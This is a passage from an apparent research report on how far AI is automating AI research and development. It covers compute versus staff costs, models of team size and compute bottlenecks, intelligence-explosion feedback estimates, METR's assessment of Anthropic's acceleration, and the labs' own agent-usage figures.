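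To estimate how quickly that share is shrinking, Tadepalli uses measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would take. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli combines this with data on how working time divides between short and long tasks, and finds that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. If both rates held, AI would automate around 92% of the remaining work each year.

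The 60% figure is probably too high for real research, because many research problems lack the automatic scoring and clearly defined scope of METR's tasks. It is also based on only 15 tasks longer than four hours. When Tadepalli fits the same curve to tasks longer than one hour, each doubling automates only about 30% of what is left.

The model also leaves out experimental compute, and in it AI never takes over the last of the human-only tasks, so Tadepalli calls it unsuited to studying full automation. If AI became better than any human at choosing research directions, this would appear in the model only as a gain in efficiency.

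### What a researcher-equivalent costs

A researcher-equivalent costs *p* × *u*, where *p* is the price of a unit of compute and *u* is the number of units needed. If AI can do the whole job, replacing a researcher saves money once this cost is less than her pay, *w*. A lab that researchers dislike has to pay them *w* + *d*, where the premium *d* makes up for its reputation, so switching to AI would start to save it money sooner than it would for its competitors.

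Anthropic's staff cost it $1.7 billion in one quarter, or about $107,000 per employee per month, according to Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*. This average covers all employees, not just researchers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that an Nvidia H800 chip rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At those prices, $107,000 would rent roughly 50 to 100 chips running day and night for a month.

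In Anthropic's safety project from April 2026, each hour of an AI agent's work cost a little over $22. At that rate, the monthly cost of one average employee would pay for six or seven agents working around the clock. But the $22 doesn't include the cost of the work people did to set up the project.

Several things determine the price of a researcher-equivalent:

- **Software.** Tadepalli cites an estimate that better algorithms make open-weight models about three times cheaper to run each year, for a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. The 90% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to almost 7 times.
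- **Hardware.** Chips deliver about 1.3 times as much computing per dollar each year. Together with the software estimate, this would cut a cost of $1 million to about $240,000 in a year.
- **Wasted work.** If an agent succeeds on one attempt in five, the lab pays for all five, and also for whoever or whatever finds the good one.
- **Other uses for the chips.** A chip that runs an AI researcher cannot serve a customer or test an idea at the same time. When chips are scarce, the income the lab gives up may exceed the rental price.

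Labs already spend considerably more on compute than on people. Denain and Wu put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research and development compute at around $5 billion. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, from Where's Your Ed At, made OpenAI's audited accounts public. TechSpot reports that the company spent $7.81 billion on research and development in total in 2024, so compute made up nearly two-thirds if the two figures count the same things. The total reached $19.18 billion in 2025, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, one of OpenAI's infrastructure partners.

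Staff and compute can be compared more directly for three other companies. Epoch AI collected the 2025 figures below from company documents and press reports. The 2026 figures come from Anthropic's stock market filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) and *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

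| Company and period | Staff | Compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $48 million | $142 million (research and development) |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $72 million | $183 million (research and development) |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $2.9 billion, including other costs | $4.1 billion (research and development) |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | $3.15 billion | $8.95 billion (all compute and infrastructure) |

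Saving on salaries does not seem to be the main attraction of automated research. If Anthropic had spent its entire staff budget for the first half of 2026 on compute instead, it could have bought only about 35% more compute. This comparison is rough, because the staff figures include people who do no research and Anthropic's compute bill for 2026 includes the cost of serving customers. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, and 1% of that would pay for almost 400 people for a year at Anthropic's average cost per employee. A lab with such a budget may care more about getting research labour that it could not hire at any reasonable salary.

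Budgets could also help outsiders estimate staff leverage. Cunningham and colleagues show that when a company minimises its costs, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which output rises when the company uses 1% more of that input. In the Cobb–Douglas formula, α is therefore the share of spending on research labour that goes to people. If a lab spends $900 million on researchers and $100 million on inference compute for research, its α is about 0.9.

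No lab publishes the figures needed for this calculation, but Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, since it cannot exceed 100%. Such fast growth would fit a falling α. The method probably understates α where talent is scarce, because a lab that cannot hire as many researchers as it wants at the going salary spends less on them than their contribution would justify.

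### Why labs might hire more people before they need fewer

Automation can increase demand for researchers before it eventually replaces them. In *AI and the Research Team*, the economist Fourie (2026) models a laboratory whose leader supplies judgement while the other members carry out the work. When AI takes over some of their tasks, each project needs fewer people but also costs less, so the laboratory takes on more projects. It needs more people overall only if the added projects require more people than automation saves.

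Let *s* be the share of the members' tasks that AI does, and *r* the cost of AI on a task as a fraction of the cost of a person. A third number, β (beta), between 0 and 1, sets how much the laboratory's output depends on carrying out work rather than on the leader's judgement. Compared with a laboratory without AI, the number of members it employs is

(1 − *s*) / (1 − (1 − *r*)*s*)^(1/(1−β))

The top of the fraction is the share of work left for people. The bottom reflects the lower cost of each project, which lets the laboratory expand. If AI can in principle do all the members' tasks, employment peaks when *s* reaches

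(β − *r*) / (β(1 − *r*))

provided that *r* is smaller than β. Otherwise AI saves too little money for the team ever to grow.

Fourie's benchmark sets β to 0.6 and *r* to 0.1, which means AI costs a tenth as much as a person. With these values, a laboratory wants 2.2 times as many people when AI does half the tasks. Demand peaks at about 6.5 times the original number when AI does 93% of the tasks, then falls to 2.5 times at 99%. At 100%, only the leader is left. Over a range of assumptions, the median peak comes when AI does 91% of the tasks.

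If enough tasks permanently require a person, the team never shrinks. At the benchmark values, 7.4% of tasks is enough. The team then grows towards a larger permanent size, because every project still needs people and there are many more projects.

The exact multiples are not reliable forecasts for AI developers. Fourie models research teams in general and holds pay constant, but a lab that tried to hire six times as many frontier researchers would drive up their salaries long before it had hired that many. The multiples also hold only if the lab has enough worthwhile projects to expand into, and an AI lab would need the compute to test them.

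There is also little evidence yet that research teams follow this path. Fourie tracked 2,279 lead researchers through 36,186 preprints and found no detectable effect of AI on the size of their teams up to the end of 2025. The data may end too early to show an effect, since a survey of social scientists dates the surge in their use of coding agents to late December 2025. Fourie's median forecast puts the peak in mid-2028 if AI can do all of the members' tasks and research groups eventually adopt it fully. If adoption instead levels off between 80% and 100%, there is only about an even chance of a peak at all.

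A growing research staff is therefore weak evidence that researchers will keep their leverage. Anthropic's headcount rose while its AI systems took on more work, which fits Fourie's model for the period before the peak. But its revenue also grew 14-fold in a year, which would explain a lot of hiring by itself. In the model's benchmark case, demand for people falls by about 60% as AI's share of the tasks rises from 93% to 99%, so researchers could be in greatest demand shortly before a lab can do without most of them. The leader keeps her job throughout, but only because Fourie assumes that AI never learns to supply the judgement.

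## Would a shortage of compute for experiments limit the gain?

An AI system that can do a researcher's whole job still has to test its ideas, which takes chips. Suppose a lab has enough chips for 300 sizeable experiments a month, and its 1,000 researchers already propose more than that. If the lab adds 10,000 AI researchers, the queue for chips gets longer, but the lab still gets 300 results a month. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls this the best objection to his view that automated research might make AI progress extremely fast.

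Automation could increase the supply of research labour by a huge factor, and the supply of chips for experiments would not grow comparably. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how many AI researchers OpenAI's chips could run if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's models. OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a person's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. Running that many would leave no chips to serve customers, but even 1% of them would far outnumber the few thousand researchers a frontier developer employs.

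AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* thought that experimental compute would probably be a bottleneck even if thinking became abundant. They also thought AI could learn more from the same chips by designing better experiments, running smaller ones and choosing projects more carefully. They guessed that AI progress might become 2 to 20 times faster.

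### Labour and experiments in one formula

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the problem with a constant-elasticity production function:

*F* = [δ · *E*^ρ + (1 − δ) · *R*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

*F* is the lab's total research effort, which determines how fast its algorithms improve. *E* is experimental compute, and *R* is research labour from people and AI together, as in the last section. The weight δ (delta) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much experiments matter relative to labour. σ is again an elasticity of substitution, but now between labour and experiments rather than between tasks. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function *E*^δ · *R*^(1−δ).

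The table below applies the formula to a lab with fixed experimental compute, a δ of 0.5 and an initial research pace of 1.

| Elasticity (σ) | Pace with 100 times the labour | Highest possible pace | Loss from halving labour at the start | Loss from halving labour after the hundredfold rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0% |
| About 0.7 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 31% | 10% |
| 1 | 10 | No limit | 29% | 29% |
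| 2 | 30 | No limit | 27% | 46% |

With an elasticity near 0, the extra labour is idle. At 0.7, a lab can use extra labour to plan its experiments better, but even infinitely many researchers would make it less than six times as fast. At 1, the possible speedup has no limit, but each tenfold increase in labour multiplies the pace by only about 3.2. Above 1, enough careful thought can largely replace experiments.

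The last two columns matter most for staff leverage. At the start, when labour and experiments are in balance, losing half the labour slows a lab considerably at any elasticity, and most when the elasticity is lowest. After AI has multiplied the labour by 100, the same loss slows a lab most when the elasticity is highest. A lab that can replace experiments with thought loses nearly half its speed, while a lab short of experiments barely slows down.

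### Four labs and two opposite estimates

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In the formula, a lab uses σ% more compute per employee when staff become 1% more expensive relative to chips, so σ can be estimated from a lab's purchases. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of headcount, wages, chip rental prices and compute.

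They ran the calculation in two ways. The first measured the "experiments" input as compute and gave a σ of 2.58, which would make labour and compute easy to substitute for each other. The second measured it as the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its main training runs, and gave −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra labour is useless without more experiments.

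The two versions differ on whether experiments became cheaper or more expensive. Suppose the price of a given amount of compute falls by 90% while a lab's main training run grows 100-fold. An experiment of a fixed size then costs a tenth as much as before, while one that uses 1% of the compute of the main run costs ten times as much. Over the decade, the labs shifted their spending from staff towards compute. If experiments were getting cheaper, the labs were buying many more of them and relying relatively less on staff, which indicates that compute and staff are substitutes. If the cost of a useful experiment was rising faster than wages, the labs were spending a growing share of their money on experiments anyway, which indicates that they could not replace experiments with more staff.

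The paper does not settle which version is right. The first has somewhat better data, but accounting for the size of training runs completely changed its estimate, which should not have happened if that version were correct.

Both results also depend on a weak assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The Epoch AI estimate in the first section of this report is that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments that year as for final training runs. An error of a constant factor would not affect the results, but a ratio that changed over time could distort both. The second result is especially sensitive to this, because a constant ratio implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

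Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive. They would like labs to assign teams random amounts of labour and compute, which would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

For now, modellers have to assume an answer. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses the Cobb–Douglas case. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that algorithmic progress depends on investment in compute, which rules out runaway acceleration from software alone. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, but researchers already extrapolate from very small models to much larger ones, and AI might learn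 to do this better.

### Is an AI lab like a factory?

The objection often rests on estimates from other industries. Writers at Epoch AI pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Davidson calculated that, with that elasticity, unlimited AI labour could make AI software progress only about six times faster. The range of economic estimates Davidson had heard of implies a ceiling between about 2 and about 100 times today's pace.

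Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and suspects the true ceiling is above 30, which corresponds to an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. In manufacturing studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically changes by a factor of about two, whereas automated research might change it by a factor of thousands. These studies also measure the effect of more workers, but not of cleverer or faster ones. Firms substitute more easily over long periods because they have time to reorganise production around whatever is plentiful, and fast AI workers might reorganise a lab in weeks.

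Davidson also argues that experiments need less compute as research succeeds. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can train twice as many models of a given ability on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu point out that greater efficiency also enlarges the effective size of the main training run, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Davidson's answer is that the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the previous ten years. The number of near-frontier experiments the world could run therefore fell a good deal, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down.

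That is evidence against a strict limit, but not conclusive evidence. The number of researchers grew rapidly during the same decade, which may have made up for the missing experiments. Some of the progress also depended on the growth in compute. Chan and colleagues mention the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. Davidson bases the estimate that a ceiling below 10 is implausible on his reasoning and on conversations with AI researchers, but the researchers in the Forethought interviews gave a range that starts at 2.

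Davidson argues against the objection, but cautiously estimates a 10–40% chance that AI progress achieves a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, with no new hardware.

A later argument is that the formula is unsuited to this question because it describes how labour and experiments combine in a single period, whereas a runaway acceleration depends on how each period affects the next. Even if extra labour could at most double the current pace, a discovery made this month might reduce the compute needed for next month's experiments or improve the researchers. The outcome then depends on how much each discovery helps with later ones, compared with how quickly discoveries get harder to make. Putting the formula inside a larger model of accumulating ideas would allow for both.

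Cunningham and colleagues doubt that anyone knows the right formula for people, AI and experiments, because it depends on how valuable greater intelligence is in research. Epoch AI objects that the standard growth models assume research can be divided among any number of researchers, when some steps have to wait for others. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), adds that growth towards infinity in a finite time would require the time per round of improvement to shrink rapidly towards zero.

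The single-period formula is better suited to questions about staff. When researchers resign, management wants to know how much work the lab will lose over the next few months, while its supply of chips stays roughly the same.

### How strong is the feedback loop?

The 15% threshold for self-sustaining acceleration in the first section, which the estimated gain of 9% per index point missed, comes from a product of three numbers. Cunningham and colleagues rewrite their condition as

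*r* × *e* × *c* > 1

The return to research, *r*, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which includes people, AI labour and experimental compute. The number *e* is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes 1% more capable, and *c* is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithms become 1% more efficient.

Algorithmic efficiency was roughly tripling each year, and so were staff and compute, so *r* is about 1. The relationship between training compute and scores on the index gives a *c* of about 6.5. To reach the threshold, *e* must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which in the paper's units is 15% more research effort for each point on the index. With the rough estimate of 9%, the product of *r*, *c* and *e* is about 0.6.

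The same paper gives another way to estimate *e*. If a lab divides its budget sensibly, *e* equals γ, the value of better models relative to more copies, multiplied by AI labour's share of research spending. The last section put γ between 0.15 and 0.3. If γ is 0.3, AI labour would have to make up about half of research spending for *e* to reach the threshold. If γ is 0.15, *e* would fall just short even if AI labour took up the entire budget. A lab that spent most of its research budget on experiments would therefore fall short in either case.

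By the same arithmetic, an *e* of 0.09 would mean that AI labour already accounts for 30% to 60% of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues think its share is probably still low compared with people's. So either 9% is too high or the range for γ is too low. The latter is quite possible, because the range is based on so little data.

Other estimates appear to favour acceleration much more. Chan and colleagues cite 2025 work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that puts the return to research effort between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI. If returns stayed at that level after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, its pace would increase tenfold in about a year and a half. The uncertainty is large, and for two of the three fields the 90% interval extends well below 1.

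One of the two main reasons this looks so different from Cunningham and colleagues' result is that Ho and Whitfill's numbers lead to acceleration only if AI has taken over all the research. A 1% gain in efficiency then amounts to 1% more researchers, and the product of *e* and *c* is 1. In the calibration for today's labs, the product is about 0.6.

The studies also count different inputs. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers in each field. Compute was also growing rapidly, so their method credits researchers with some progress that came from having more chips. Chan and colleagues warn that this would make the estimated returns too high for a world where compute stops growing. Other errors could make the estimates too low. For instance, they mostly ignore improvements made after a model's initial training. Cunningham and colleagues include compute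 as an input, so the same progress is divided among more inputs and the return is lower.

A Cobb–Douglas function gives a sense of how much a compute shortage could limit the gain. If people account for a third of research costs, as the salary estimate in the first section suggests, then increasing labour alone captures only a third of the return. Ho and Whitfill's range shrinks to between 0.4 and 0.6, and progress would not accelerate on its own even after full automation. If labour could easily replace experiments, the original range of 1.2 to 1.9 would still apply. The disagreement depends on the elasticity that Whitfill and Wu could not determine.

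The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) judges that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, whereas the figures of 15% and 9% imply that it is short by a factor of less than two. On the same scale, Naam's judgement would put the gain per point at about 1.5% to 3%. Naam argues partly that research has sharply diminishing returns, so keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and better AI may be needed just to avoid slowing down.

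In a second essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), Naam compares AI systems' performance on benchmarks with their performance on work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's tests are 33 times longer than those OpenAI found in its internal work and 41 times longer than those Google found. This gap is a good reason to distrust forecasts of research automation that rely on benchmarks alone.

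According to Salvaggio (2026) in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Naam's claim in September 2026 that there were no signs of runaway acceleration is compatible with a considerable speed-up, such as the rough doubling of Anthropic's pace that METR later estimated. Naam also expects AI to progress very rapidly compared with almost any other technology, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated its progress.

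### Replacing researchers without going faster

If experiments limit the pace of research, a developer gains little speed from extra AI labour, but it also loses little when people leave. In a lab with an elasticity of 0.7 whose AI systems have multiplied its research labour by 100, the human researchers supply 1% of that labour if AI can do the whole job. If they all resigned, research would slow by only about 0.14%. Even if their departure halved the lab's research labour, because many tasks still needed people, research would slow by about 10%.

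A shortage of compute for experiments therefore makes researchers easier to replace, even though it seems to make automated research less important. The lab that can run 300 experiments a month needs only enough AI labour to design, run and interpret them as well as its 1,000 researchers do now. Fewer than 10,000 AI researchers would be enough, let alone 20 million. If the lab can buy that much AI labour, it can continue at its old speed without its human researchers.

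AI researchers would use some of the chips that the lab could otherwise use for experiments. If replacing the staff took 5% of the chips set aside for experiments, the lab would run 5% fewer experiments, and its research would slow by at most about 5%. The lab could make up that loss by buying more chips. Its research might even speed up. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* is based on the point that automated research should bring faster progress even without a self-sustaining explosion, as long as compute keeps growing.

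This reasoning applies only once AI labour is plentiful, because a shortage of chips does not weaken researchers' position until something else can do their work. The table's fourth column applies to a lab that relies on people and has just enough of them to keep its chips busy. Such a lab would lose 27% to 50% of its speed if it lost half its labour. Chan and colleagues think that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were only a tenth as many human researchers today.

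### Why would a lab short of chips pay researchers so much?

The very high pay of top researchers looks odd if experiments are the scarce input, because a company would not normally pay so much for more of something it already has in excess.

One explanation for researchers' high pay is that people are now scarcer than chips. When two inputs are hard to substitute for each other and one grows much faster, the slower-growing one becomes more valuable. The world's AI computing capacity more than triples each year, and the number of people who can lead a large training run almost certainly grows more slowly. If this explanation is right, high pay is evidence that compute for experiments is not yet the main limit on progress, and that losing researchers would still hurt a lab.

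Another explanation is that the best researchers save compute. A researcher with good taste changes what the lab learns from each experiment, which the formula leaves out because it treats *R* as a quantity of interchangeable labour. One way to include this effect is to replace *E* with *q* × *E*, where *q* is the amount a lab learns per unit of experimental compute. Raising *q* by 1% is then worth as much as 1% more chips. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, most of it on experiments, so a researcher who raised *q* by 1% would have been worth nearly $50 million a year. A shortage of chips makes that skill more valuable and reduces the value of hiring more people to run experiments.

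Researchers think quality matters a great deal. Davidson reports a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times. Eight guesses are not much evidence, but an effect even half that size would justify very high pay for a few people.

Demand for talented researchers who save compute cannot fully explain the rise in pay, because pay has also risen sharply for less exceptional researchers, such as the ordinary algorithm researchers in China. Labs apparently wanted more people to do the work as well as better people to direct it, which fits the first explanation.

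If the second explanation is even partly right, staff leverage would become concentrated in fewer people as AI took over running experiments. A lab might barely slow down after losing hundreds of engineers, yet suffer badly if the twenty people who decide which experiments to run left together. To replace them, the lab would need an AI system that chose experiments about as well as they do. More copies of a system with mediocre judgement would only add proposals to a queue that is already too long.

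## How much AI research had AI taken over by late 2026?

By late 2026, AI systems wrote most of Anthropic's code, and agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked about three times as many hours as its people did. People at both companies still decided what to study and which results to trust. The public evidence on how far AI could replace them is mostly indirect, consisting of an outside estimate of how much faster Anthropic is progressing, the labs' own counts of what their agents do, and tests of particular research skills.

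### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic let METR look into how much AI was speeding up its research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal test results for released and unreleased models, records of training compute and staffing, and employee surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees, but it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

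The public part of the case rests mainly on AECI, an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). In *dprkay's Shortform*, the blogger dprkay (2026) puts the new trend at about 29 points a year, which would make the old one about 15.

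Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a wide interval for the overall speed-up, roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other labs' models.

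Some of the gain might be a single jump instead of a lasting change of pace. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic staff were using by March 2026, scored far above earlier models. When dprkay redrew the graph with a jump at Mythos, the trend afterwards was 1.63 times as steep as before. When the change in slope started ten weeks later, to give researchers time to use the model, the figure was 1.69. Both fits show progress speeding up, but by less than METR's headline figure. Mowshowitz thinks it was defensible to read the public models' scores as a jump alone, but that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

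METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI assistance causes about 80% of it, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Taken literally, if Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI assistance would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Without the other factors, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.7 times its old pace.

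Anthropic's researchers did not all agree about the cause. METR quotes 11 of them, by dprkay's count. Two mention hiring, which one ranks as the top cause and the other puts in the top two. Another preferred an explanation unrelated to AI, but Anthropic removed that explanation from the published text.

Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material, which would have made it harder for Anthropic to steer the result. But outsiders cannot test the 80% figure, and METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations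 even for those who saw it.

Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access and let it use their models for free. Anthropic chose to invite METR, and a finding of rapid acceleration supported Amodei's public argument for slowing down. The finding could also have appealed to investors shortly before the company sold its shares.

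Anthropic's earlier public statement was more cautious than METR's. In August, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

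Anthropic uses the factor of two as an early warning. Its policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, if AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

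### What a doubled pace implies about researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers' work by more than that, because progress also depends on other inputs. Cotra works out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

The calculation assumes that a model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so the growth rates of the two add. If each used to supply half of the growth, and compute keeps growing as before, software must improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate. If software used to supply two-thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows a range of 2 to 3.

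Better software in turn comes from research labour and experiments. Cotra assumes a Cobb–Douglas function in which the two matter equally, so labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and the human workforce is still growing at roughly its old rate. Cotra therefore puts the required increase in labour at about 10 times, with considerable uncertainty. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

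The labour needed to triple the pace of software progress depends heavily on the assumption about experiments. In Cotra's version, it takes 9 times the labour. The formula from the last section gives about 6 times with an elasticity of 2, and more than 20 times with an elasticity of about 0.7. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that elasticity, so the tenfold figure is best treated as an illustration.

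Even if it is right, it doesn't show that AI can replace anyone. Cotra compares the effect to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. In that picture, AI multiplies what each person does:

*R* = *m* × *H*

where *m* is the speed-up and *H* the number of researchers. If half of them leave, research labour falls by half, whether *m* is 1 or 10. In Cotra's formula, the lab's software progress then slows by 29%.

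If the lab's software had been improving three times as fast as before AI, it would still improve about 2.1 times as fast with half the people. A developer that only wanted to keep up its pre-AI pace could lose many researchers and still do so. But a competitor with equally good AI and a full staff would still be improving its software at three times the pre-AI pace, so the resignations would set the lab back in a race.

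### What the labs count

The labs' own figures are larger than METR's estimate, partly because they measure different things. The table gives five of the labs' figures. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and merged code is code that a company has accepted into its shared codebase.

| Measure | Change | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude's share of code merged at Anthropic | From low single digits before February 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 | Lines of code |
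| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026 | Lines of code |
| Median use of Codex in OpenAI's research department | Up 56-fold from November 2025 to June 2026 | Text and code that the AI produced |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding inference | Up 100-fold in six months, as of July 2026 | Computing power |
| Agent-workdays for each human workday in OpenAI's research organisation | From below 1 before June 2026 to 3.1 in mid-August | Running time |

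None of these figures measures research output. An engineer can merge eight times as much code without learning eight times as much, and Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. AI may write longer code than a person would for the same job. It also does jobs that no one would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to that for four years, so the fixes were probably worth much less to it than four years of an engineer's work.

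More code can still be evidence of faster research. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, all the standard economic models imply that coding agents have more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers achieve. Others at METR disagree. The size of the gain depends on how much coding contributes to research. If coding accounts for a third of research in a Cobb–Douglas function and everything else stays the same, eight times the code doubles research output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. If it accounts for a tenth, output rises by 23%.

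Staff surveys are more direct but not much more reliable. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings, four times as fast. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and for counting a missing answer as a no. The later reports of a twelvefold gain therefore add little support to Cotra's tenfold estimate.

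The OpenAI rows in the table measure inputs, so an agent that spends a day on a dead end adds as much running time as one that spends a day solving the problem. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, also defines "researcher" to include managers and people who build infrastructure.

These inputs have still grown quickly. The 56-fold and 100-fold increases both amount to doubling about once a month, and *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson) finds a similar rate in OpenAI's usage, valued at the prices outside customers pay. By mid-August the median researcher was using over $600 of AI a day at those prices, and the top tenth over $7,000. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported a figure of up to $23,000 a day.

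At $600 a day, the AI costs about $12,600 over a month of 21 working days, or about an eighth of the $107,000 a month that the average Anthropic employee costs. At $7,000 a day, it costs about $147,000 a month, more than the employee. OpenAI probably spends much less to run the models than it charges customers, but for its heaviest users, AI had become a research expense comparable to the cost of an employee.

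### What AI does at each stage of research

OpenAI sorted its agents' output by stage of research and found that very little of it was high-level planning. This is partly because plans are shorter than code, so the amount of text understates how much agents contribute to decisions. But OpenAI also says that people set its research priorities, and Anthropic thinks people are still better at choosing which problems matter.

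AI has gone further in designing experiments. Anthropic's April 2026 safety project tested whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored each method by how far it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The AI agents designed all their own experiments and closed 97%. However, their method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, and people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it. A precise score greatly helps an agent that can try hundreds of ideas, but many research questions lack one.

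AI has taken over coding more completely than any other stage of research. By mid-2026, many at Anthropic thought Claude's code was about as good as their own. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded without corrections in 76% of sessions in May, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another copy of Claude. In October, OpenAI's agents, working without human help, finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The success rate was only 25% for code that serves finished models to users. The two companies chose different tasks and judged success differently, so OpenAI's lower numbers do not show that Claude is the better programmer.

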